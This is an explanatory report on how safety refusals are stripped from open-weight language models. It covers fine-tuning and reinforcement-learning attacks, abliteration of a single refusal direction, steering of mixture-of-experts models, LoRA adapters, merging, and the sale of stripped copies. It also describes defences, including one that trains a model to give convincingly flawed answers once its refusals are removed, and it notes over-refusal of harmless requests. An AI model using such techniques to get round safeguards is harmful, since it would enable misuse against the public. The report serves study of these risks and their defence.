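A model learns nothing from a group of identical answers, and Feng and colleagues propose a defence that uses this. Before release, the developer trains the model to be almost certain of its wording when it refuses a harmful request, so that every answer in a group is nearly the same refusal. They prove that the size of each training adjustment is at most proportional to the square root of the model's uncertainty, so it shrinks towards zero as the model becomes more certain. A second component adds noise to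 the unlikely tokens, so that pushing the model away from refusal tends to produce gibberish.

In their tests, this reduced harmful answers after reinforcement learning by 52% on average, compared with 3% and 10% for two defences designed against supervised fine-tuning. Performance on ordinary tasks fell by only 0.3%. However, the experiments covered only small models, and the defence is aimed at one kind of attack. The researchers combine it with another defence to counter attackers who start with supervised fine-tuning.

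Another weakness of the method is that its graders reward answers for looking helpful without checking that they are true. *Fool's Gold*, by Russinovich, the lead researcher of the Microsoft study, describes a defence that exploits this. It trains a model to behave normally on release but to give convincing answers with a critical error once someone has removed its refusals. When Russinovich repeated the earlier attack on a 14-billion-parameter model with this defence, it again removed most refusals, but 53% to 65% of the answers to hazardous questions contained a fatal error, compared with 7% to 8% without the defence. The grader did not detect the errors, and in the more thorough of two runs it scored the defended model's answers higher than the undefended model's.

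A modified grader reduced the share of fatally flawed answers to between 26% and 32%, though some refusals came back. Supervised fine-tuning also weakened the defence. After the attacker edited the defended model's weights to remove its refusals, 83% of its answers contained a fatal error. Fine-tuning it on 100 hazardous answers from another model, whose refusals had already been removed, cut that to 30%. When Russinovich repeated this with deliberately falsified answers, the error rate was 87%.

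## Editing the weights directly: abliteration and its limits

Abliteration changes a model's weights in a single calculation, without the many small training adjustments that supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning make. It came out of research into how models represent refusal, and it works because that representation is surprisingly simple.

### One direction for refusal

While a language model processes text, it keeps its intermediate results in a long list of numbers called its internal state. Each layer of the model reads this list and adds to it. Researchers often treat the list as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, where a concept can correspond to a direction. Similarly, a screen stores each colour as amounts of red, green and blue, and making any colour more orange means adding a lot of red and a little green.

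*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) reports that one direction in a model's internal state largely controlled refusal in each of 13 open-weight chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. The team found the direction by comparing each model's average internal state on harmful requests with its average on harmless ones. Suppressing it made the models answer many harmful requests they would otherwise have refused. Adding it made them refuse harmless requests too, including one for the benefits of yoga, which a model declined because yoga could be dangerous.

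The yoga result shows that suppressing the direction does more than damage the model, since damage would not explain why the opposite change makes the model refuse nearly everything. Some strings of nonsense text can also get models to answer harmful requests. In the one small model the researchers examined, such a string worked at least partly by suppressing the same direction.

Suppressing the direction while the model runs requires special software. Arditi and colleagues showed that permanently editing the weights has exactly the same effect, because the edited model can no longer produce that part of its internal state. The edited model is an ordinary file that its owner can run or share.

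Later research has complicated this account. *Minionese* (2026) describes findings that many different directions can control refusal and that models represent a request's harmfulness separately from the decision to refuse it. An edited model may therefore still represent a request as harmful while answering it.

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 sets of requests that models should decline or are prone to decline, including some that lack necessary information or ask for things a model can't do. Each set had its own direction. Strengthening any of these directions increased refusals in much the same way, and the choice of direction mainly affected their wording. Removing the safety direction almost eliminated safety refusals but left refusal rates of roughly 30% to 50% on the unclear or impossible requests. Those remaining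 refusals offer little protection against misuse, since a model that still asks for missing details can also help someone with a weapon. Removing a direction calculated from all 11 sets combined suppressed most of them as well. The experiments used three models with at most about nine billion parameters.

### Why it needs so little

Finding the refusal direction requires only requests, not example answers or a grader, because the relevant internal state exists before the model writes anything. Arditi and colleagues used 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests from public collections, plus 32 of each for checking. This small number is enough because averaging cancels out most of what is peculiar to any one request.

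Abliteration also takes little computation. Processing a token takes about two operations per parameter, compared with about six for training on it. For a 70-billion-parameter model, processing 256 requests of 50 tokens each takes about 1.8 × 10¹⁵ operations. The GPU in the earlier fine-tuning example would finish in 12 seconds, compared with 70 minutes for one pass over 5,000 training examples. Most of the cost probably comes from loading the model and testing possible edits. Arditi and colleagues put the total for a 70-billion-parameter model at less than $5.

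That is no cheaper than the $2.50 of GPU time Volkov needed to fine-tune a model of the same size. Abliteration mainly saves data and skill, because software can now do the whole job. In May 2026, the Financial Times used a freely available program to remove the safeguards from Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes, without specialist hardware. The edited model answered questions that the original had refused, including one about the lethal dose of a poison. Kawin Ethayarajh of the University of Chicago, quoted in the Irish Times' reprint of the report, *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*, thinks that removal once took a more informed and persistent person and is now much easier for an average one.

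The test is good evidence that the labour cost has fallen, since journalists could do the work. It is weaker evidence about the resulting model, because the article doesn't give the model's size, its refusal rate before and after, or any measure of how much ability it kept.

### How much searching an edit takes

The result of an edit depends on its strength and where in the model it is made, so finding a good one usually takes several tries. Larger models have more places to edit, which could make the search longer. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) tested this on Llama models with one, three and eight billion parameters, after adding defences against fine-tuning. A full search covered 48 versions of the smallest model and 96 of the largest. Trying 20 versions at random achieved, on average, 64% of the full search's success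 rate for the smallest models and 66% for the largest. The researchers concluded that the number of tries does not need to grow with model size.

Their averages leave out the three-billion-parameter models, for which the figure works out to about 43%. So the results vary a good deal, but they show no sign that larger models need more tries. Three sizes from one family of models are a weak basis for predictions about a model more than 100 times as large. Even if the number of tries stays the same, each one costs more on a larger model.

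The scoring was also generous. Kuo and colleagues counted a request as answered if any of the edited versions answered it, but most people would want one modified model that works for everything. For the eight-billion-parameter model with one of the defences, they also chose a single version in advance using separate requests. Its success rates on three sets of harmful requests were 58%, 84% and 8%, compared with 73%, 96% and 93% for the full search. Ten versions chosen in advance came close to the full search on all three sets.

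The single edits that Arditi and colleagues made also varied in how well they worked. An edited 72-billion-parameter Qwen model gave harmful answers to 78% of test requests. The edited 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 did so for only 4% with the developer's standard instructions, which are given to the model before each conversation, and for 63% without them. Anyone who holds the weights can leave these instructions out. When Lermen and colleagues fine-tuned the same Llama 2 model, it refused almost nothing. The two studies used different judges, so their results are not exactly comparable, but fine-tuning probably removed refusals more thoroughly from this model. In the Microsoft comparison, competent edits worked about as well as training with a grader on a single request.

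### Loss of ability after editing

An edit can affect more than refusal, because the model may use the same part of its internal state for other things. *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (2026) tested an edited model on harmless chemistry tasks. David and Gervais (2026), in *Measuring Safety Alignment Effects in Autonomous Security Agents*, tested several modified models as agents that use software tools to complete a task over many steps. The table below shows the results of both studies and of two already described.

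| Study | Model | Test | Original | Edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arditi and colleagues | Llama 3, 70 billion | Broad knowledge | 79.9% | 79.8% |
| Arditi and colleagues | Llama 3, 70 billion | School mathematics | 91.2% | 90.8% |
| Kuo and colleagues | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | Broad knowledge | 68.0% | 67.0% |
| *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* | Llama 3.3, 70 billion | Average score on 20 chemistry tasks | 0.87 | 0.81 |
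| David and Gervais | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | Successes in 150 attempts at security tasks | 5 | 0 |

A careful edit barely lowers a model's scores on ordinary tests. The chemistry result is only slightly outside what chance could explain. In the 2024 experiments, scores dropped consistently on one test, which measures whether a model repeats popular falsehoods. The largest edited model in each of the five families scored 1.0 to 3.5 percentage points lower than the original. The researchers suggest this is because questions about conspiracies and stereotypes are close to the subjects that models learn to refuse.

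Less careful edits can do much more damage, as with the broken Ministral copies in the Microsoft comparison. *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods* (Young, 2025) reports changes in school mathematics scores ranging from a gain of 1.5 percentage points to a loss of 18.8, depending on the model and the method. Two of the methods changed the average score by less than 0.3 points, so choosing a better method can avoid most of the loss.

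The security study shows a kind of damage that a quiz would not detect. An agent has to write its commands in a fixed format so that other software can carry them out, and the edited Llama model could no longer do this reliably. David and Gervais classified 124 of its 150 attempts as tool failures, compared with 35 for the original. Tool failures are more informative than the success rate because the original succeeded only five times. The edited model came from a third party, and the way that person compressed or packaged it may have caused some of the failures.

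Other models in the same study did not follow this pattern. An edited seven-billion-parameter coding model succeeded three times and the original eight times, a difference that could be chance. Less-restricted versions of two Gemma 4 models did far better than the originals, with 21 successes against 1 and 16 against 0. Removing refusals does not explain the improvement in at least the larger model, because the original never refused in these tests. Both less-restricted versions were also better at ordinary programming. None of the Gemma models, restricted or not, completed any of the hardest tasks, which required proving that a flaw could be triggered or that a repair had worked.

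Kuo and colleagues point out that a malicious user could also keep both models, sending harmless questions to the original and the rest to the edited copy. The edited copy's loss of ability then matters only for requests that the original would have refused.

### Mixture-of-experts models and Kimi K2.5

Most of this evidence comes from models in which every token passes through all the weights. Many of the largest models instead use a mixture of experts, which splits part of each layer into many separate blocks called experts. A small component called a router picks a few of them for each token. In Kimi K2.5, the router picks eight of 384 experts, and one more expert is always active.

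The design makes editing harder because most of the experts are idle at any moment. An experimenter who watches the model read a few hundred requests learns little about the experts that the router rarely picks. Kimi K2.5 is also harder to edit because its developer stores the experts in a compressed form that software has to unpack before using them. *White-Box Attacks on the Best Open-Weight Model* reports that unpacking them with standard software would have taken hours on rented machines.

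The experimenter, a former financial trader who had worked on AI safety for little more than a month, tried to change Kimi K2.5's behaviour by steering it, which means altering its internal state while it runs. The first target was political bias. On politically sensitive questions in English, the model favoured the Chinese Communist Party about half the time, and simple steering reduced this to 7%. Most of the remaining failures came on requests for help with something illegal, such as sabotage, which the model might have refused anyway.

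Steering worked much less well on refusals and on the same political bias in Chinese. The experimenter got the model to stop refusing harmful test questions only by combining steering with other methods. The proposed explanation is that the developer had added the English bias on purpose, so it was fairly separate from the rest of the model's behaviour. Refusals may have many sources, including any training that makes a model generally kind.

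This is plausible, but the mixed direction that Joad and colleagues calculated suppressed many kinds of refusal at once in much smaller models. The difficulty with Kimi K2.5 could also have come from its size, its design or the experimenter's inexperience, and one person's attempt isn't enough to tell which.

A mixture-of-experts design alone does not seem to prevent steering. In *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models*, Marbut, Wheeler and Olson (2026) steered three small and medium-sized models of this kind into answering roughly 65% to 95% of harmful requests. With no safety instructions, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b went from answering 10% to 94%. The other two models answered 46% and 64% before steering, so they had less refusal to remove. The method works because all the experts feed into the same internal state, where the researchers could suppress the refusal direction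 without knowing which expert had produced it.

Marbut and colleagues then tried to trace refusal to individual experts. Steering with the signal from a single expert achieved 78% of the full effect on average, provided they could search the model for a good one. The experts that the router picked most often for harmful requests were usually not the best ones to target. Refusal therefore seems to be spread unevenly through these models. The researchers expect their results to carry over to full-size models but lacked the computing power to check.

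### Claims about frontier-size models

People who make or study edited models report that safeguards can be removed very quickly. The developer of the program used in the Financial Times test said he had removed them from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release. Google replied that abliteration is a known challenge for all open models. But the 90-minute figure is the developer's own claim rather than a measurement, and the two Gemma 4 models in the security study have only 26 and 31 billion parameters, about a thirtieth as many as Kimi K2.5.

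Adam Hadley, who runs the counter-terrorism organisation Tech Against Terrorism, writes in CTC Sentinel (2026) that people have stripped the safeguards from large open-weight models within days of release, and that researchers have demonstrated targeted removal on Kimi K2, an earlier trillion-parameter model. He also describes abliteration at frontier scale as uncertain and often damaging to performance, and gives no success rate or ability score for the large models. His organisation tested two stripped models, which complied with 89% and 100% of terrorism-related requests, but he doesn't give their sizes.

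Some evidence suggests that editing removes refusals less completely from large models. In a reply to a reader, the Kimi K2.5 experimenter wrote that the largest models edited with one popular program were about a fifth of Kimi K2.5's size and still seemed to refuse around 30 of 100 harmful requests. The program could not handle Kimi K2.5 without substantial changes. The experimenter also passed on an AI assistant's estimate that the computing for editing Kimi K2.5 could easily cost more than $100. That estimate is reasonable, since scaling the 2024 figure of $5 in proportion to parameters gives about $70. Neither number includes the work of adapting the software.

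Hadley says he knows of no major open-weight release whose developer has published an attempt to remove its safeguards. OpenAI's work on gpt-oss is at least a partial exception, although Wallace and colleagues used reinforcement learning rather than editing the weights directly. Hadley wrote in July 2026 that nobody outside the companies developing the newest and largest models, such as the 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi K3, could say how well their safeguards would hold. He added that a competent team could find out in a few weeks.

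Even if editing works poorly on models this large, frontier models are not much safer, because an attacker can use fine-tuning instead, which has already removed most of Kimi K2.5's refusals for less than $500 of computing. If editing turned out to work equally well on such models, the main change would be that people without the skill to fine-tune them could remove their refusals too.

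## Adapters, merges and ready-made copies: a cost paid once

The person who removes a model's refusals bears the costs described so far. Anyone who receives a copy of the result can use it without repeating the work, and the file can be surprisingly small.

### Storing a change in a small file

Most of a language model's weights sit in large grids of numbers called matrices. Ordinary fine-tuning can change every number in every matrix, so the modified model takes up as much space as the original. *LoRA* (2021) introduced a way to leave the original matrices alone and store each change separately, as two much thinner matrices that are multiplied together.

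A multiplication table shows how this saves space. A table with 100 rows and 100 columns has 10,000 entries, but anyone can rebuild it from the 100 numbers down the side and the 100 along the top. One such table can describe only a very simple change, because its rows are all multiples of one another, so a LoRA adapter adds several tables together. The number of tables is the adapter's rank.

*Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives the general formula. A matrix contains inputs × outputs numbers, while its adapter contains rank × (inputs + outputs). For a matrix of 8,192 by 8,192 and an adapter of rank 16:

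full matrix = 8,192 × 8,192 = 67,108,864 numbers

adapter = 16 × (8,192 + 8,192) = 262,144 numbers, or 0.4%

If the same ratio held throughout a 70-billion-parameter model, the adapter would contain about 270 million numbers. At 16 bits per number, that is roughly 550 megabytes, compared with 140 gigabytes for the whole model. At 100 megabits per second, the adapter would take about 45 seconds to download and the model about three hours. The recipient still needs the original model, but can get it from its developer.

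Training an adapter also takes less equipment. For GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, *LoRA* reports that the method can cut the number of trained parameters by a factor of 10,000, but GPU memory only by a factor of three, because the GPU still has to hold the original weights. Adapters matched or beat full fine-tuning on the ordinary language tasks in the paper, and Lermen and colleagues' Llama 2 result, obtained with LoRA, shows that adapters can also remove refusals.

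### Merging by arithmetic

A user can keep an adapter as a separate file or merge it into the model by adding its numbers to the original weights. Merging produces a complete modified model that runs as fast as the original. At rank 16, it takes about 33 operations per weight, or 2.3 × 10¹² for a 70-billion-parameter model. One pass of training in the earlier fine-tuning example took about 270,000 times as many operations. Reading and writing the files takes much longer than the arithmetic.

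People can also merge two complete models that descend from the same original. The simplest way is to average them, weight by weight. For a single weight, the calculation might look like this:

| | Value of the weight | Change from the original |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.500 | |
| Model A | 0.540 | +0.040 |
| Model B | 0.470 | −0.030 |
| Average of A and B | 0.505 | +0.005 |

The average contains half of each model's change (+0.020 and −0.015). If A had lost its refusals and B had learned medicine, the merged model might refuse less and know some medicine, or the two changes might interfere with each other.

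None of this works between unrelated models. If their matrices have different sizes, they can't be added. If the sizes match but the models were trained separately from scratch, the addition is possible but usually useless, because a number in the same position has a different function in each model. An adapter that removes refusals from one model may work on its close relatives, but someone has to pay for a new removal for each new model trained from scratch.

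### How far unsafe behaviour carries over

Few published experiments measure how merging affects safety. *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging* (Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 finding by Hammoud and colleagues that merging a misaligned model with aligned ones can make the result less safe. Its own experiment suggests that the outcome depends on which model's training changed the weights more.

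The researchers trained one version of a one-billion-parameter model to refuse harmful requests, including requests disguised to get past its safeguards, and another to grade medical requests on a four-point scale of harmfulness. They then merged the two in equal parts using four standard methods.

| Model | Harmful requests refused | Harm graded correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 28.7% | 0.3% |
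| Trained to refuse | 88.0% | 0.8% |
| Trained to grade | 0.8% | 77.0% |
| Four merged models | 81.1% to 85.3% | 0.6% to 12.9% |

The grading model hardly ever refused, yet every merged model refused more than 80% of the time. Refusal training had changed the weights four to five times as much as grading training had, and the larger change dominated the merged models. When the researchers cut the refusal examples from about 262,000 to 9,000 to match the grading set, simple averaging produced a model that refused 58.8% of harmful requests. Another method lowered this to 29.2%. Grading accuracy never recovered above 20%, which is worse than guessing.

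Merging a model with one that doesn't refuse may therefore produce a model that still refuses. Removing refusals can take very little training, so the change it makes may be small and easily overridden. This is only an inference, because Choudhary and colleagues merged a refusing model with a grader, not with a model trained to comply, and they used only equal proportions. But their merged model lost the grading skill, so combining a model stripped of refusals with a specialist one may also lose what made the specialist useful.

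Another experiment, *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025), blended each of two chat models, with 7 billion and 12 billion parameters, with its own base model, the version that exists before training in conversation and safety. Safety scores on a test of toxic language fell as the share of the base model rose, and levelled off near the base model's own score. Blending weakened the models' restraint but did not uncover hidden knowledge, since scores on questions about hazardous knowledge barely moved, staying between 60% and 62% for the smaller model.

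The paper argues that such blends add no new risk, because the base model is already public and any blend is at least as safe. That seems too strong. A base model has little restraint but follows instructions poorly. A blend could in principle combine that lack of restraint with the chat model's helpfulness, sparing its maker the much larger cost of teaching a base model to follow instructions. The experiment can't settle this, because its toxic-language test doesn't measure willingness to help with a crime.

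The same arithmetic can restore safeguards. *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging* (2025) averaged fine-tuned models with their earlier versions and recovered much of the safety lost in fine-tuning, while improving performance on the new task. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes related methods for restoring lost safety and removing unsafe knowledge. These methods help companies that damage their models' safeguards by accident, but people who remove safeguards on purpose have no reason to use them.

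The evidence on merging is thin and comes from small models. This limitation matters less because people can share the benefits of a removal without merging, by passing on a complete modified copy.

### Dividing the cost

Sharing changes what the cost of removal means. Averaged over everyone who uses a modified model, it is:

cost per user = cost of the first removal ÷ number of users + cost of a download or subscription

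The Chinese company Zhipu AI (Z.ai outside China) released GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, in August 2026. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026), a blog post about Anthropic's analysis of the model, puts the first term, the cost of removing the safeguards, at about $1,200. Split among a thousand users, that is $1.20 each, but a single user who removes them for private use pays the whole amount.

Sharing seems to be common, judging by figures from the developer of the removal program in the Financial Times test. In the Irish Times' reprint, he says that people have used the program to make more than 3,500 modified models, which others have downloaded 13 million times. At that average of about 3,700 downloads per model, a $1,200 removal would cost 32 cents per download. The developer has an interest in reporting large numbers, and he gave these to a newspaper without supporting data.

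Downloads are also a poor guide to the number of users. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025), a study of modified models on the sharing site Hugging Face, notes that the site doesn't publish how many different people download a model. Someone who rents a new machine each day may download the same file each day. But the count leaves out copies that people pass on privately or get from other sites. The study also found that the 20 most popular providers accounted for nearly 86% of downloads, so a typical modified model probably has far fewer downloads than the average.

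### What is in circulation

In July 2026, Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models with tags indicating that someone had removed their safeguards, according to *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). *Uncensored AI in the Wild* found 8,608 collections of model files in 2025. The lower 2026 count isn't evidence of a decline, because the earlier search used broader terms, including "roleplay", and so counted many models that the later one would have missed.

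Because a tag doesn't prove that a model complies, the 2025 study tested 20 modified models with unsafe requests about subjects such as election disinformation, crime and evading regulations. On average, they complied with 80.0% of the requests, compared with 19.2% for unmodified models. Size made little difference, and some modified models with 14 billion parameters complied as often as others with 70 billion.

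These counts are better evidence about small models than about frontier ones, because more than half of the models in the 2025 study came in a file format designed for ordinary consumer computers, which can't run the largest models. But stripped versions of much larger models have since appeared. Stokel-Walker found several copies of GLM-5.3 on Hugging Face in November 2026, along with one advertised as an unrestricted version of Kimi K3.1, another Chinese model. The creator of one GLM-5.3 copy claims that it refuses only 7.5% of harmful requests. No independent test supports that figure, though Stokel-Walker reports that GLM-5.3 complied with every harmful request in one set of Anthropic's tests after the researchers had removed its restrictions.

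New copies can appear soon after a release. The program's developer claimed 90 minutes for Gemma 4, which is a fairly small model, but GLM-5.3 did not take long either.

### Buying access instead of a copy

Zhipu announced GLM-5.3 on August 14, 2026, but held back the weights until August 28. Zhipu said the model had become better than planned at finding security flaws, and that it wanted to strengthen the safeguards first (Cornelißen, 2026, *GLM-5.3*). On August 31, a California startup launched a hosted version without many of the usual safeguards (Wright, 2026, *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model*). Any work Zhipu did on the safeguards during the two-week delay held up the startup for at most three days after the release.

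Subscriptions start at $20 a month, according to *AI Safety Removal Service Sells for $20 a Month* (Mills, 2026). GLM-5.3 is free to download, but Cornelißen puts the minimum memory for running it at 217 gigabytes, which would take three 80-gigabyte GPUs. Renting three GPUs from a specialist company costs about $6 to $20 an hour, based on prices IntuitionLabs found, so a month's subscription costs as much as one to three hours of rental. The subscription probably limits how much a customer can use the model, but it is far cheaper for occasional questions. It also requires no skill beyond using a website or connecting a program to one.

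This is a recent change. In October 2025, *Uncensored AI in the Wild* found one uncensored model among 529 on a large marketplace for hosted models.

The startup edited GLM-5.3's weights to suppress refusal, and it promises on its website that the model's reasoning, coding and ability to work as an agent "carry over unchanged". Careful edits have come close to preserving performance on ordinary tests, but David and Gervais saw failures in an edited model's use of software tools, which is a reason to check the startup's claim independently. A spokesperson told Wright that the startup's models won't write text describing child sexual abuse or self-harm.

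A hosted service is riskier for a criminal than a private copy, because the provider can see requests, close accounts and give records to the police. Private use also makes it hard to learn what people do with these models, as the public radio station WYSU (2026) explains. Criminals can build their own services too. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) studies uncensored models that support such services and describes malicious use of these models as increasing.

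Stripping GLM-5.3's safeguards may add less than sellers imply. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that simple techniques got past the original model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Zhipu. If they are right, anyone who buys a stripped copy is paying mainly for convenience.

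### The dispute over hosting and selling

Hugging Face prohibits models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. A model stripped of its safeguards isn't necessarily designed for any of those purposes, so the platform has to judge intent. In early October 2026, it took down a copy of GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it for offensive cyber work. Stokel-Walker found that the same creator still offered another stripped copy of GLM-5.3, which users could download after accepting conditions. Other models openly marketed for cyberattacks also remained available, and Hugging Face did not answer questions about the difference in treatment. Uploaders can easily satisfy a rule based on stated purpose by changing a model's description.

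GitHub, which hosts the removal program that the Financial Times used, has a similar policy. It told the newspaper it bans content that directly supports unlawful attacks, but not code that people could use to develop malware, because such code is useful for teaching and for security work. Meta gave the newspaper no official comment. According to someone close to Meta, the company tests what its open models can do before release, and holds back any that pose a "catastrophic" risk unless it can lower that risk enough.

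People who strip safeguards from models say they are removing an obstacle rather than creating a weapon. The program's developer told Stokel-Walker that it "turns a model into an answering machine". The California startup advertises its model for offensive security work and for testing AI agents. Security testers do need to attack systems, with the owners' permission, to find weaknesses before criminals do, so a model that refuses everything resembling an attack is little use to them. Wright reports that many customers complained when Anthropic's Fable 5 refused harmless requests about cybersecurity and biology.

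Hugging Face had this problem itself in 2026, when an attacker broke into its systems and a commercial frontier model refused to help. The company turned instead to GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, according to SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026). The incident is good evidence that refusals can hinder defenders, but weaker evidence for selling stripped models, because the ordinary open-weight version was enough.

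Developers can also give vetted defenders access to a powerful closed model. Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos Preview, and Fasano and colleagues say the participants found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. But this helps only the defenders the company accepts, who may not include small firms or independent researchers. Fasano and colleagues acknowledge that GLM-5.3 can benefit defenders as well as attackers.

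Critics object mainly to the scale. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could strip a model themselves, but that offering stripped models to everyone is different. The figures above support him, since a free download is a much smaller obstacle to a casual offender than a $1,200 removal that requires expertise. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called it alarming that American companies can sell access to dangerous capabilities without regulation. Wright notes that no federal policy requires developers to build in particular safeguards, and that the US government's voluntary pre-release checks exempt open-source models.

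After some members of Congress saw a demonstration of these models in April 2026, Representative Andy Ogles described the software as available on "kind of the black market". WYSU points out that the models and the tools to make them are on Hugging Face and GitHub, which are not black markets. Andrew Arditi, whose research made abliteration possible, told Stokel-Walker that he feels "a bit torn" about whether platforms should host abliterated models.

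There is little public evidence so far of major attacks using the strongest of these models. On October 6, 2026, more than a month after the release of GLM-5.3, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert wrote that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to it. *GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026) reports that Lambert thinks this weakens the case for banning open models. The lack of attributed attacks does count against predictions of immediate disaster. But a month is a short time for someone to plan an attack and for others to discover and investigate it, and an attacker who runs a private copy leaves no record with a developer to show which model was used.

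## How the cost has changed since 2022

Published prices for removing a model's refusals range from about 20 cents to about $1,200. They don't fall steadily over time because the studies used models of very different sizes and counted different expenses. The table below lists the main measurements by year.

The earliest entry in the table, *Alpaca* (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, 2023), taught a small model with no chat training to follow instructions. It did not remove safeguards, but Volkov later used its run as the starting point for a claim about falling costs. *BadLlama* (Gade, Lermen and colleagues, 2023), also in the table, removed refusals from a mid-sized version of Llama 2-Chat. "Under" means the researchers gave an upper limit instead of an exact cost, and a dash marks a missing figure.

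| Study | Route | Parameters | Examples | Cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taori and colleagues, March 2023 | Instruction training; no refusals to remove | 7 billion | 52,000 | 24 GPU-hours; under $600 with examples | Judged about as useful as an OpenAI model |
| Qi and colleagues, 2023 | Fine-tuning service for GPT-3.5 Turbo | — | 10 | Under $0.20 | Harmful answers rose from 1.8% to 88.8% |
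| Lermen and colleagues, October 2023 | Supervised fine-tuning | 70 billion | About 5,000 | Under $200 with examples | Refusals fell from 95% to 0.6% |
| Gade and colleagues, November 2023 | Supervised fine-tuning | 13 billion | About 18,000 | Under $200; tens of GPU-hours | — |
| Arditi and colleagues, 2024 | Abliteration | 70 billion | 320 requests, no answers | Under $5 | 4% to 78% of harmful requests answered, depending on the model |
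| Volkov, July 2024 | Supervised fine-tuning | 8 billion | Up to 23,000, reused | 5 GPU-minutes; under $0.50 | Answers on chemical and biological topics rose from 4% to 96% |
| Volkov, July 2024 | Supervised fine-tuning | 70 billion | Up to 23,000, reused | 45 GPU-minutes; under $2.50 | Answers on the same topics rose from 7% to 96% |
| Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025 | Supervised fine-tuning | 1 to 405 billion | 51 | — | Compliance rose from mostly under 5% to as much as 95% |
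| Feng and colleagues, 2025 | Reinforcement learning | 3 to 8 billion | 4,000 requests, no answers | 1.33 to 1.83 GPU-hours | Harmful answers rose from 6% to 79% in one model |
| Russinovich and colleagues, 2026 | Reinforcement learning | 7 to 20 billion | 1 request, no answer | — | Harmful answers rose from 13% to 93% in one model |
| *Defending Against Harmful Supervision Hidden in Benign Samples*, 2026 | Supervised fine-tuning | 7 billion | 2,500 | 4 GPU-minutes; about $0.20 | — |
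| *Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models*, 2026 | Fine-tuning | About 120 billion | — | $9 with examples | Refusals weakened |
| Kimi K2.5 evaluation, April 2026 | Supervised fine-tuning | About 1 trillion | — | Under $500; ten hours of work | Refusals fell from 100% to 5% |
| Anthropic's analysis of GLM-5.3, as Vonk reports it, 2026 | — | — | — | About $1,200 | Every harmful request answered in one set of tests |

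Eight of the 14 entries give only an upper bound in dollars. Two of the three studies that used the fewest examples give no cost.

### From hundreds of GPU-hours to minutes

In 2024, Volkov wrote that better algorithms had cut the GPU time needed to remove safeguards from hundreds of hours in 2022 to tens of hours in 2023 and minutes in 2024. According to an appendix, these figures are for models of similar ability, not similar size, judged against the score of the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 on a broad knowledge test.

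The 2022 figure comes from a March 2023 run in which Taori and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter model for three hours on eight GPUs, or 24 GPU-hours. Volkov scaled this up to the 65-billion-parameter model of the same family, which gives about 223 GPU-hours. The run didn't remove any refusals, because the model had never had safety training. Volkov also notes that most open-weight models still had none in 2024, so there was probably little to remove in 2022. The removals in the table begin in October 2023.

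The 2023 figure comes from a private communication about Gade and colleagues' work on a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. That model is probably less capable than the comparison requires, since Volkov sets the standard at about 68% and even the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 scored only 62% in Lermen and colleagues' tests. Only the 2024 figure, five minutes for the smaller Llama 3, is a documented measurement of how long it took to remove a model's safeguards.

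Taken at face value, going from 223 GPU-hours to five minutes is a 2,700-fold fall. It splits roughly like this:

| Cause | Reduction in GPU time |
|---|---|
| Smaller model for the same ability (65 billion to 8 billion parameters) | 8-fold |
| Fewer examples (52,000 to between 5,000 and 23,000) | 2- to 10-fold |
| Software that schedules the chip's work better | 8-fold |
| Everything else | 4- to 18-fold |

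The third figure is Volkov's estimate, and the others follow from the numbers in the two studies. The range for examples is wide because Volkov describes two sets totalling about 23,000 examples, but five minutes seems too short to train on them all. Better chips explain none of the fall, since both teams used Nvidia A100 GPUs.

Much of "everything else" is probably the inefficiency of the 2023 run. By the earlier formula, one pass over 52,000 examples of 300 tokens should take a seven-billion-parameter model about 1.2 GPU-hours, but the actual run took 24. Taori and colleagues may have made several passes, but they also said they could have trained more efficiently. Volkov therefore credits better algorithms with savings that came partly from smaller models and partly from the inefficiency of the original run.

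Looser tests could also make removal look cheaper, but nobody can say by how much, because the two studies being compared used different tests. Taori and colleagues ran blind comparisons between their model's answers and those of an OpenAI model. Their model won 90 and lost 89, but they didn't measure refusals. Volkov counted a model's attempts to answer harmful requests. Volkov also found 11 ways of measuring attack success in the research literature, eight of which used their own sets of requests.

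### Little change for small models since 2024

Volkov expected a further two- to tenfold reduction to be possible in 2025. The later figures for small models show no such fall. Removing the safeguards from an eight-billion-parameter model took five GPU-minutes in 2024. Feng and colleagues' supervised runs in 2025 took 1.00 to 1.83 GPU-hours for models of that size or smaller, and the 2026 run on a seven-billion-parameter model took about four minutes.

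The methods may have kept improving even so. The later researchers were studying defences and had no reason to seek the lowest possible cost, and reducing a bill of 20 cents would save little.

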